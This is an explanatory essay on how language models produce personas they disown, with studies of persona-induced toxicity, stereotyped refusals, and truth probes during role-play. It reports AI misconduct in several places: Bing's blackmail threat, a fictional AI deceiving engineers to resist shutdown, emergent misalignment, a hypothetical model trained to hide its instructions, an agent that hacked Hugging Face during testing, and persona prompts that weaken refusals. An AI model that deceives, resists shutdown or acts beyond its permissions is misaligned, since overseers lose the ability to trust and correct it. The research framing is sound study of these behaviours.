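# What Fiction and Role-Play Show About Characters a Language Model Disowns

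## What does it mean for a disowned character to stay available?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, while playing Aristotle, say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) start from this contrast in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and ask whether the role changes only the model's words or also what it internally represents as true. What a model says about its own conduct can differ from what its characters do in a similar way. Suppose a user asks a chat model whether it would accept shutdown, and it says yes. The user then asks for a short story about an AI facing shutdown, and the model writes about a machine that deceives its engineers to keep running.

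In both cases the model disowns a claim or a way of acting in one setting and produces it in another. Whether this is worrying depends on how the model acquired such characters and how its training affected them.

### Where the characters come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Finetuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Material in the prompt reaches the model in context and doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

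Predicting text well means predicting the people in it. Suppose Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue that story, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. A persona is a character, human or not, that a model speaks or acts as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more strictly as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona.

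The Assistant persona is the helpful character that post-training teaches a chat model to present. The model answers in its own voice when it answers as the Assistant, with no story or assigned persona in the prompt. A story frame is any part of a prompt that presents the output as fiction, role-play or someone else's words.

People usually give a villain's speech in a novel less influence on what they believe because it is fictional. This is an example of truth-based discounting, which means giving a text less influence on one's beliefs because it is false, fictional or unreliable. Next-word prediction does not obviously require this, since training rewards a correct guess at a flat-earther's next sentence as much as a correct guess at an astronomer's. A network might therefore use the false claim only when predicting that speaker, or the claim might also influence the answers the model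 gives as itself. A discounted character is a persona whose claims or conduct the model treats as false, fictional or not its own.

### Available, believed, default

Three properties of a persona are easy to confuse. A persona is *available* if the model can still produce it in some context, whatever the model believes or prefers. Its claims are *believed* if the model represents them as true. Researchers test this by challenging the model, checking whether it later reasons from the claims, or reading its internal activations. A persona is the *default* if the model presents it when nothing in the prompt calls for another.

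The Aristotle persona is available but is not the default. Whether the model believes what the persona says is a separate question with its own experiments. A model also does not necessarily believe what its default character says. For example, developers who want a chat model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it does not know them. The default character would then routinely assert something that the model represents as false.

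*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no persona lies, but the system as a whole conceals what it can produce elsewhere.

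Availability also comes in degrees. A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so "available" has to mean something like "turns up often enough, with little enough effort, to matter". Removing a persona in that sense is harder than changing the default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) aims to make a persona difficult to elicit even when a user explicitly prompts for it.

### Role-play and the persona selection model

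*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a base model becomes a conversational agent without further training. Someone begins the conversation with a script that contains a description of a helpful AI and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what a speaker who fits the description would say next. Each new exchange extends the script, so the character can drift far from the one its designers wrote. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose messages to users in February 2023 included a blackmail threat and a declaration of love.

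Shanahan and his co-authors compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it has not settled on one part. A person playing 20 questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits those answers. They think characters work the same way. At any moment the model maintains a distribution over all the characters compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows it. They conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

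If that is right, the Assistant who disowns Aristotle is also a role the model plays, and the disavowal is one character's remark about another. We don't need a hidden motive to explain the AI that resists shutdown either, because the training data contain *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and much commentary on both. But Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for its answers, may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. This is a large caveat, because developers post-train nearly every chat model the public uses.

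Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, extend the idea to those post-trained models. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about whether the Assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the example has the Assistant answer question *x* with *y*, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. Post-training still leaves a distribution, so chance and context still affect which Assistant appears.

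This explains emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model that learns to slip security holes into code may also say it wants to harm people, because a character who does one is more likely to do the other. When the training prompt openly asks for insecure code, the broad effect disappears. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Most of their evidence, though, consists of explanations for results researchers already knew, which is weaker support than correct predictions would be.

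The authors doubt that the Assistant explains everything, and they lay out a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple "router" might choose among personas in pursuit of a goal that none of them has. Another persona might also be playing the Assistant, or the Assistant might be sincere but in a story that ends badly for it.

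In an experiment that bears directly on disowned characters, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message that promised a coin flip between two tasks, one that the model likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The message was cut off just before the result. In their main example, the model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically stayed near even odds. Claude was continuing the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer "persona leakage" as one explanation, and do not think the result decides between their views. It does count against the view that post-training changes only one character.

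It is also unsettled how much of the Assistant the base model already contains. According to *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the strong form of the persona selection model predicts that one could understand all of a post-trained model's behaviour by interrogating its base model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, raises the concern that heavier post-training may make future models less persona-like.

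### A formula for the gap

A short piece of probability makes these ideas easier to compare. Write *c* for a persona. Then

p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(c | prompt) × p(output | c, prompt)

The formula multiplies the chance that this prompt calls up a persona by the chance that the persona would produce this output, then adds the results over all personas. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a continuous version for human dialogue, integrating over a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They argue that pretraining pushes a base model towards that mixture, because training shrinks the difference between the model's predictions and what people wrote. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a cruder mixture of one well-behaved and one ill-behaved component, whose weights shift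 with the prompt.

The formula describes a model's output probabilities, but nobody has proved that the model computes them this way. Many different mixtures of personas could produce the same probabilities, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one. It also does not show that a network stores characters separately or picks one before it writes.

In a hypothetical case, a model before post-training adopts a villain persona on 5% of ordinary questions and 80% of prompts framed as stories. The villain's output is harmful 90% of the time, and no other persona produces harmful output. Training then reduces the villain's frequency on ordinary questions to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The last row of the table shows an alternative kind of training, which makes the villain's output less harmful without changing how often the villain appears.

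| | Villain appears, ordinary question | Villain appears, story frame | Villain is harmful | Harm in own voice | Harm under story frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 80% | 90% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Training changes when the villain appears | 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 0.09% | 72% |
| Training changes the villain | 5% | 80% | 1.8% | 0.09% | 1.44% |

Both kinds of training cut harm in the model's own voice fifty-fold, to exactly the same level, so an evaluator who asked only ordinary questions could not tell them apart. When the request is framed as a story, the amount of harm differs between them by a factor of 50.

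Real training may well do some of each. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes the speaker's personality largely independent of context. If that were strictly true, the 80% would fall as well. They compared seven open-weight base models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models predicted their own output very well and human conversation much less well, while the base models predicted the two about equally well. This is good evidence that tuning narrows the model's voice in everyday dialogue, but it doesn't show whether villains in stories become rarer.

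### Four readings

If someone measures a gap like the one in the table's middle row, it has at least four possible interpretations, and more than one can be true of the same model.

The persona may have survived post-training, which taught the model when to bring the villain out but left the villain unchanged. If so, the villain should appear in stories about as often as it did in the base model, but less often when the model speaks in its own voice. It should also have the same cluster of traits from story to story, and cues other than fiction should bring it back, such as a long, strange conversation or a little finetuning on bad examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model, which fits this reading.

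The model's beliefs may instead change with the context, so that it represents the Sun as circling the Earth while it plays Aristotle. If so, internal measures of truth should shift when the role begins and shift back when it ends, and the model in character should defend the claim under pressure and reason from it. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to sample the same answer many times. The answers will vary if the model is making them up and stay the same if it is stating a falsehood in "good faith". A character that is trying to deceive may also answer consistently, but it has to change its story for listeners who know different things. The shutdown example fits this reading poorly, because accepting shutdown is more about behavior than about facts.

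A third possibility involves no character. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and the Assistant, so refusals that a model learned there may not carry over to stories. If so, the model should be as likely to produce the unwanted material through a kindly narrator as through a villain, or in any other format that training missed. Training on refusal examples set in stories should then close the gap without changing any character's personality. But some refusals do carry over. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a highly dangerous document, with no chat formatting, the model changed the subject every time. This explanation therefore looks more plausible for milder content than for the most dangerous.

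The simplest reading is that the Assistant wrote fiction because the user asked for it, as a novelist writes a murderer. On this reading, the Assistant persona was present throughout, and the 72% counts menacing dialogue that the user wanted. If so, the villain should disappear when the user drops the story, and it should talk about terrible things without giving usable instructions for them. A model that readily writes about a thieving AI should also still decline to move actual money. That last prediction is worth checking because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a user whom a role-playing agent has tricked into sending real money to a real account will take little comfort from hearing that it was only playing a part.

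## How differently do models behave in character and in their own voice?

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues made an early large measurement, reported in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). They used the system message, a part of the prompt that governs a whole conversation, to assign 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Sixty-nine were historical figures, including dictators, journalists and athletes. Twelve were ordinary names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". The model then had to talk about 123 subjects, mostly countries, religions, races, professions and other groups of people.

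Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers sampled five replies for each pairing of persona and subject and kept the highest score. They also measured how often the model answered, because it sometimes refused a toxic request on one try and complied on another. In a separate task, the model completed 2,000 phrases from an existing collection, which the researchers had sampled evenly across levels of toxicity.

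| Persona | Chance of answering a toxic request | Toxicity, talking about a subject | Toxicity, completing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The most toxic persona, "a terrible person", scored 0.64, which gives the paper its headline figure of a sixfold increase. But toxicity depended heavily on the persona. The Muhammad Ali persona roughly tripled the default score, while "a good person" scored below the default.

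The persona "a normal person" answered toxic requests about three times as often as ChatGPT did without a persona, although what it wrote was hardly more toxic. Some of ChatGPT's refusals seem to have depended on the Assistant persona, since they weakened when even a harmless character replaced it. This fits the idea that refusals learned in ordinary dialogue do not fully carry over to other formats. But that idea can't fully explain the result, because "a good person" refused nearly as often as the Assistant did.

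The design also makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the model to say something negative about each subject. When it only had to complete a phrase, the dictators' average fell from 0.40 to 0.16, not far above the default of 0.09. The researchers also kept the highest of five scores, so the results are close to a worst case. A model that answers 13% of the time, for example, will answer at least once in five independent tries about half the time. The design explains less of the gap for the openly wicked personas, since "a bad person" still scored 0.42 on the phrases.

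Deshpande and colleagues found that some groups, including certain races, received about three times as much toxicity as others, whichever of the 90 personas was speaking. Because this pattern held across personas, it probably comes from the underlying model rather than the characters.

### Disowning a stereotype and then acting on it

Playing a character can also change which questions a model answers correctly. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether physically disabled people are worse at mathematics, and it argued that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. When they then had it answer a mathematics question as a physically disabled person, it said it couldn't because of the disability. It solved the same problem when answering as an able-bodied person.

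To find out how common this was, the researchers tested 19 personas that varied by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. They used questions from 24 datasets, 22 of which were parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other two tested programming and reasoning about sport. The researchers worded the persona instruction in three ways and ran each version three times, so every accuracy figure is an average of nine runs. They also tested "a human", "an average human" and no persona. The "human" persona scored about the same as no persona, so asking for a character did not by itself hurt the model's performance.

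The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, a relative drop like going from 60% correct to 40%. The two personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona's accuracy was 69% below the "human" persona's in college chemistry but only 11% below it in high-school world history, so the model's portrayal of what a religious person knows varied by subject. The personas of a man, a woman and a white person showed no significant overall drop.

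When the model played a physically disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to attempt the question. The rest were wrong answers that didn't mention disability. These are worse for the user in one respect, because a refusal that cites a stereotype at least shows what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues also told the model not to make stereotypical assumptions, but such instructions had little or no effect.

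The model was imitating a stereotype that it rejected in its own voice. Several personas, including the physically disabled one, scored below the "average human" baseline, and being disabled does not give a person less than average knowledge of world history. This answers much of the objection that the model was only following instructions. The objection has some basis, because one of the persona instructions called for the knowledge and abilities of the assigned person, and a faithful imitation of most people would fail college chemistry.

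The share of personas affected varied between models: 42% for GPT-4-Turbo, 80% for Llama-2-70b-chat and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, and 100% for the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The threshold is low, since a persona counts as affected if it does significantly worse on at least one of 24 datasets. Still, the two versions of ChatGPT-3.5 show that a newer release can be worse.

### Separating the persona from the wording

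Models also respond to small changes in wording that have nothing to do with character. To control for this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested seven models with 162 personas from 12 categories and with 30 control personas, which were differently worded versions of "a helpful assistant". If the models' behavior varied as much across the controls as across the real personas, wording alone could explain the differences.

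On the question-answering tests, scores with the control personas mostly stayed close to the score with no persona, while scores with the real personas varied more. The largest spread was on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher on it with its best persona, an asexual person, than with its worst, a person with a fascist ideology. Averaged across the three question-answering datasets, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 20.77 points apart. For GPT-4 the difference was 4.58 points, the smallest of the seven models.

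The gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of personas, so 162 real personas would show a wider range than 30 controls even if both groups varied equally. The statistical tests show that the personas' results differ by more than chance, but not that a typical persona makes much difference, which is hard to judge from the best and worst results.

Some of the differences look like competent acting. Across the models, MMLU scores rose with the persona's education, from high school to college to graduate school. A fascist persona that repeats false beliefs may also be an accurate portrait. But personas of men and women consistently outscored those of nonbinary and transgender people on the same exam, which no reasonable idea of acting explains.

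Playing an expert rarely helped. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, where the model without a persona ranked third, but 56th on the whole exam, where the model without a persona ranked first. Luz de Araujo and Roth also found very different refusal rates for personas whose descriptions mean the same thing, which suggests that the model is probably reacting to the wording rather than to a settled view of the character.

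### From 2023 to current models

These studies used models from 2023 and early 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company removed GPT-4o, a newer model than any of these, from ChatGPT in February 2026 and began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol that July. The sixfold increase in toxicity is therefore a historical result and can't be assumed to hold for today's chat models.

The three studies don't show a trend either, because they measured different things. One measured toxicity, another measured accuracy relative to a "human" persona, and the third measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst personas on a much longer list. Both studies of accuracy found the smallest effects in versions of GPT-4. This is some reason to expect personas to interfere less with the knowledge of more capable models, but not to expect those models to write milder villains, and they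 might well write more convincing ones.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accompanied a set of test scenarios based on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and says a small part of it comes from judging older models by more recent policies. The results show compliance with each section of the Model Spec, but they don't measure the gap between a character and the Assistant. Measuring that gap would require giving the same model the same request with and without the character.

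### Depiction, usable content and action

These numbers don't measure how much of the gap is a fault. Suppose a user and a model are writing a thriller about a bank fraud. In one chapter the thief gloats over his victims. In another he explains a method that would work against a real bank. Suppose also that the model has access to the user's payment account and, while narrating as the thief, sends a real transfer.

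The gloating is depiction. The user wanted a repellent character, and a model that refused to write him would be a worse writing partner without making anyone safer. The working method is usable content, because a reader can copy it out of the story and follow it. The transfer is an action. Usable content and actions are failures because they have effects outside the story, and the fictional frame does not reduce those effects.

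By this standard, much of the gap that Deshpande and colleagues measured is depiction, since they asked for a bad person's negative opinions. Their examples also show that abuse can be both depiction and usable content, because an insult against a real ethnic group works just as well after someone copies it out of a role-play. Attributing invented abuse to a real person, such as Muhammad Ali, may also defame him.

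Who asked for the character also matters. A company that uses a chat model in a product can assign the persona in a system message that its customers never see. A customer who came for help with a bill has reason to complain about hostile replies, even if the same words would be fine for someone who had asked for a hostile character.

The errors that Gupta and colleagues found are not menacing, but they are easier to classify as failures. Someone who asks a model to solve a math problem intends to use the answer, whichever character gives it. If the model gives a worse answer because of the character's religion, it has failed at the task, and the user may never find out.

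### What developers allow in fiction

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) makes a similar distinction, mostly by giving every instruction a level of authority. The highest level is "root", which no user or outside developer can override. System, developer and user instructions come next, followed by "guidelines", which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

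More serious departures from the default need more explicit permission. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which a user can change only by asking. The model may therefore play an Aristotle who places the Earth at the centre of the universe if the user requests it, but not because it guesses that the user would enjoy it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the edition of 29 October 2026 has a similar rule about perspective, under which users and developers may explicitly ask for a point of view, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it.

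OpenAI similarly says that a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request overrides a lower-level policy against abuse. That user has consented to the insults, so the example doesn't settle the harder case of a character who insults other people.

The rules are much stricter about usable content. OpenAI's red lines, which apply wherever its models run, forbid using them to facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, torture or the creation of biological weapons. Working instructions for a weapon facilitate such harm even if a character recites them, whereas a novel about a massacre does not. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition from 2025, describes the same division between erotica and gore, which are permissible in appropriate contexts, and information hazards (details that could help someone cause harm), which are restricted.

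Under the 2025 edition, these limits stay the same however long a role-play runs. The model's own earlier messages have no authority, and it must not let them influence how it interprets higher-level rules. If a character has spent fifty messages explaining that he obeys no law, those messages do not give the model permission to act that way. This is OpenAI's answer to the drift that Shanahan and colleagues described. Whether models follow the rule in the middle of a story has to be tested.

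In the 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledges that a language model can continue any text, but says it designed its chat models to play only one participant, "the assistant". It uses "model" and "assistant" almost interchangeably. On this view, the assistant plays the pirate and remains responsible for it. Infobae reports that the October 2026 edition replaces "the assistant" with "GPT" because people now use the models in many different settings.

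For some users, OpenAI restricts even what the model may depict. In December 2025 it added principles that tell the model to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with users aged 13 to 17. In October 2025 it had added a root-level section about users who treat the model as a companion. That section, as OpenAI summarises it, discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent. Even a gentle character could do this, because the risk comes from the user's relationship with the character.

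Rules about actions matter more now that models have begun to operate software. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes a new root-level rule from the October 2026 edition. The rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. The author finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

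This rule covers a situation that resembles fiction but isn't a story. A model that takes its surroundings for a test may act as though nothing it does has consequences. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the revision followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The incident shows why such a rule matters, because a test affected a real company, but the article does not establish that the agent thought it was in a simulation or that this kind of confusion caused the hack.

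Anthropic guides Claude with a document it calls a constitution. The blog thezvi contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Under OpenAI's approach, whether a model helps with a dark scene in a novel depends on which instruction has the higher authority. Under an approach based on character, it would seem to depend more on whether a decent and sensible writer would agree to help. That allows for cases that no rule anticipated, but makes it harder for an outsider to predict the answer or show that it was wrong.

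Written rules describe how a company wants its models to behave. CNA reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models do not fully reflect the October 2026 edition of its rules. The company said the same of an earlier edition in March, and gave among its reasons that training can never cover every context and that models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways. Training is likely to miss contexts such as unusual characters and long stories.

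### How automated judges confuse the categories

Studies with half a million replies need automated scoring, which can easily miss the difference between writing about a bad act and helping someone commit it. Perspective API, for example, measures how toxic a text seems. A villain's insult scores highly whether or not the user wanted a villain, while a calm, courteous explanation of how to poison someone could score close to zero.

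Many evaluators now use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. The verdict depends on how much context the judge is given. It may classify a villain's monologue as the model's own opinion if it is given only the reply, but with the whole conversation it may rate harmful instructions that would work in reality as harmless because they appear in a story. In either case, the judge can't reliably tell from the text alone whether the model has acted, since "I have transferred the money" could be a line in a novel or a report from an agent with access to a bank account. Evaluators have to check the record of what the software did.

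These mistakes can greatly change the size of the gap. Suppose a judge flags 70 of 100 replies written in character and 2 of 100 in the model's own voice, a 35-fold difference. A person then reads the flagged replies and finds usable content in only 4 of the in-character ones and in both of the others, so the difference in real failures is twofold. If the judge also missed a few politely worded instructions, the true ratio could be higher or lower, depending on which set of replies contained them.

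A low toxicity score in character can also mislead. Some models play villains badly, and an unconvincing villain will score as less toxic even if the model would still give dangerous details while playing a more agreeable character. Safety evaluators should therefore score how menacing a character is separately from how much usable detail the model gives, and test a kindly narrator as well as a villain.

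## Does a model in character believe what the character says?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all of space. A reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model believes this while it plays Darwin or only predicts that Darwin would have said it. In June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by testing whether a model stands by such a claim and reasons from it, and how it represents the claim internally.

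The personas were historical because nobody knows what an invented character is supposed to believe. The errors of Darwin's era, for example, are on record, and a modern model reliably identifies them as errors. Ten of the 15 main personas were real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Using types made the results depend less on the details of one person's life.

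For each persona, the researchers had another language model write 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the aether exists but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a model that became more credulous in character would give both more credence. If it gives more credence only to the aether, the persona is the likely cause.

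Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and repeated the key tests on a much smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

### Four ways to produce a Darwin

The lightest method was a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Another method gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers in context, without naming the person. With all 32, Llama answered identity questions as the right character about half the time. It did much better with famous people than with obscure ones.

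For in-character finetuning, the researchers trained the model on 300 answers per persona that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in that role. The questions were the same for all 15 personas and included whether people can truly change and which smell brings back a memory. Much of this training therefore taught Darwin's voice and outlook rather than the outdated science that the tests covered.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the most intensive method, in the first public implementation of the training that AI companies use to shape an assistant's personality. The training starts from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A teacher model answers prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then makes the model in training more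 likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. Finally, the model writes about itself in character and talks with itself, and the researchers finetune it on the resulting 12,000 transcripts.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether this produced more than a performance. They trained three small models on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one, then told them to drop any role-play and answer as themselves. Models given a persona only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models mostly stayed in character, so the training had changed the default persona. But the test measured how the models talked, and an assistant can be sarcastic without believing anything false.

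Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the method to their historical figures, using constitutions that covered each figure's worldview as well as voice. They also checked the lighter methods, and found that Llama identified itself as the character 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after in-character finetuning. So if those models don't believe what they say, it isn't because they failed to adopt the role.

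### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow finetuning. They mostly used models finetuned on bad medical advice. Their Llama version gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0% before finetuning.

This comparison is useful because nobody asks such a model to play a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest that it may still have adopted a worse one, but it speaks as itself, so a fictional role can't explain what it says.

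### Challenging the claim, reasoning from it and probing it

In the challenge test, the researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second language model judged whether the first stood by the claim. In the reasoning test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. For a claim about the aether, the question might be how light crosses the empty space between the stars. A model that was only reciting Darwin's opinion could easily answer with modern physics.

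The third measure was a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 plain true statements and 800 plain false ones, then rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The probe shift is how far a training method moves a set of false statements up that scale. Finetuning can also change how a model encodes truth, so they trained a new probe for each finetuned model.

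| Llama 3.3 70B after | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character finetuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

After in-character finetuning, the model usually gave up the persona's false beliefs when challenged but stayed in character. In an example that Sturgeon and colleagues published, Darwin admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty about the aether. The same models stood by 64.9% of true statements from the character's era, so they could resist a challenge. They defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. Playing the persona therefore made the models a little more likely to defend its mistakes, but they still defended true statements far more often.

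Open Character Training produced a very different Darwin. The model defended 62.3% of the persona's false beliefs, almost the other Darwin's rate for truths, but only 13.5% of the falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. On Qwen, it defended 41.6% of the false beliefs, compared with 17.3% after in-character finetuning. The two Darwins' opening statements alone gave little sign of this difference.

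The experiment doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. Open Character Training used preferences as well as examples, added the model's own writing about itself, and started from an explicit description of the character's worldview. The researchers left the persona's system prompt in place when they tested both kinds of model. The 62.3% is therefore the rate for a model told to be Darwin, and we don't know whether the same model would defend the aether when speaking as the Assistant.

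The behavioural results for emergent misalignment come from a different set of statements. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 390 falsehoods in 13 categories, ranging from Holocaust denial to harmless errors such as placing Paris in Germany. The misaligned model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including the harmless ones, where its probe scores had barely changed. Stubbornness therefore explains part of the 56%, but not all of it, because the model defended only 35% of the true statements that the researchers had attributed to it, and the original model showed the opposite preference. We still can't tell from the table whether the misaligned model is more or less convinced than the heavily trained Darwin.

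Behaviour can also mislead. A skilled actor playing a medieval astronomer would spend all evening defending the claim that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and reasoning from it. If a model abandons a claim at the first challenge, that is decent evidence that it didn't believe the claim, but a model that stands firm could either believe it or be acting well.

### How much the probe adds

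After in-character finetuning, the personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the probe's scale, up 0.05, while true statements from the same eras scored 0.86. The false beliefs therefore started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. The probe may be responding partly to plausibility, since educated people once made these errors. Comparing the same statements before and after training reduces this problem, because a statement's plausibility should not change much when the model learns to talk like Darwin.

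The +0.124 for Open Character Training needs more careful interpretation than the other two figures in the column, because it measures how much more the believed falsehoods rose than the rejected ones, while they measure a simple rise. It also comes from layer 30, one of the network's successive stages of processing. Around that layer, the probe for the original Llama no longer separated true from false once the statements appeared in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked and where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the figure is +0.201 and is positive for all 15 personas. In-character finetuning had almost no effect on this measure.

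The size of the shift also depends on the probe. The original model's probe put the layer 56 figure at only +0.04, but when the researchers kept that probe's direction and recalibrated its scale for the trained model, they got +0.39. When they removed the part of the activations that distinguished the two groups of statements by topic and era, 61% of the effect remained. So Open Character Training probably moved the persona's beliefs towards what the model represents as true, but nobody can say precisely how far.

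The misaligned model's shift of +0.28 is an average over two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. These two categories shifted the most in all three models tested. Everyday falsehoods shifted by about 0.01 in Llama. More training on harmful data generally produced a larger shift. It was +0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice, +0.28 after about 7,000, and +0.51 in a model trained on three harmful datasets, which was misaligned 38% of the time.

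The researchers trained an Ada Lovelace persona on as many examples as the misaligned model, with the same settings, to check whether the misaligned model differed from the finetuned Darwins only because it had received more training. With about 7,000 examples each, the Lovelace model defended 3.3% of her false beliefs and the misaligned model defended 45.8% of its falsehoods. The probe shift was +0.17 for the Lovelace model and +0.44 for the misaligned model.

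A Qwen model trained on insecure code also shifted by +0.23 on historical denial. Insecure code is not a set of false statements about the world, so this shift is harder to explain than one caused by bad medical advice, which may teach a model to assert falsehoods in its own voice. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that in-character finetuning points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. The results fit this hypothesis but don't establish it.

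At least for the finetuned historical personas, the probe scores and the model's behaviour are related, but only weakly, so neither measure can replace the other. The model defended a false belief about 7% of the time when the belief's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

### Do truth probes follow the truth or the role?

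The most direct reply so far is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026). They point out that Sturgeon and colleagues had presented the statements to the probe as something the user said, so it is unclear whether the model would have made those claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues had reported that moving the statements into the model's own turn changed little. Von Klinski's group instead collected false answers that three models gave while playing 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

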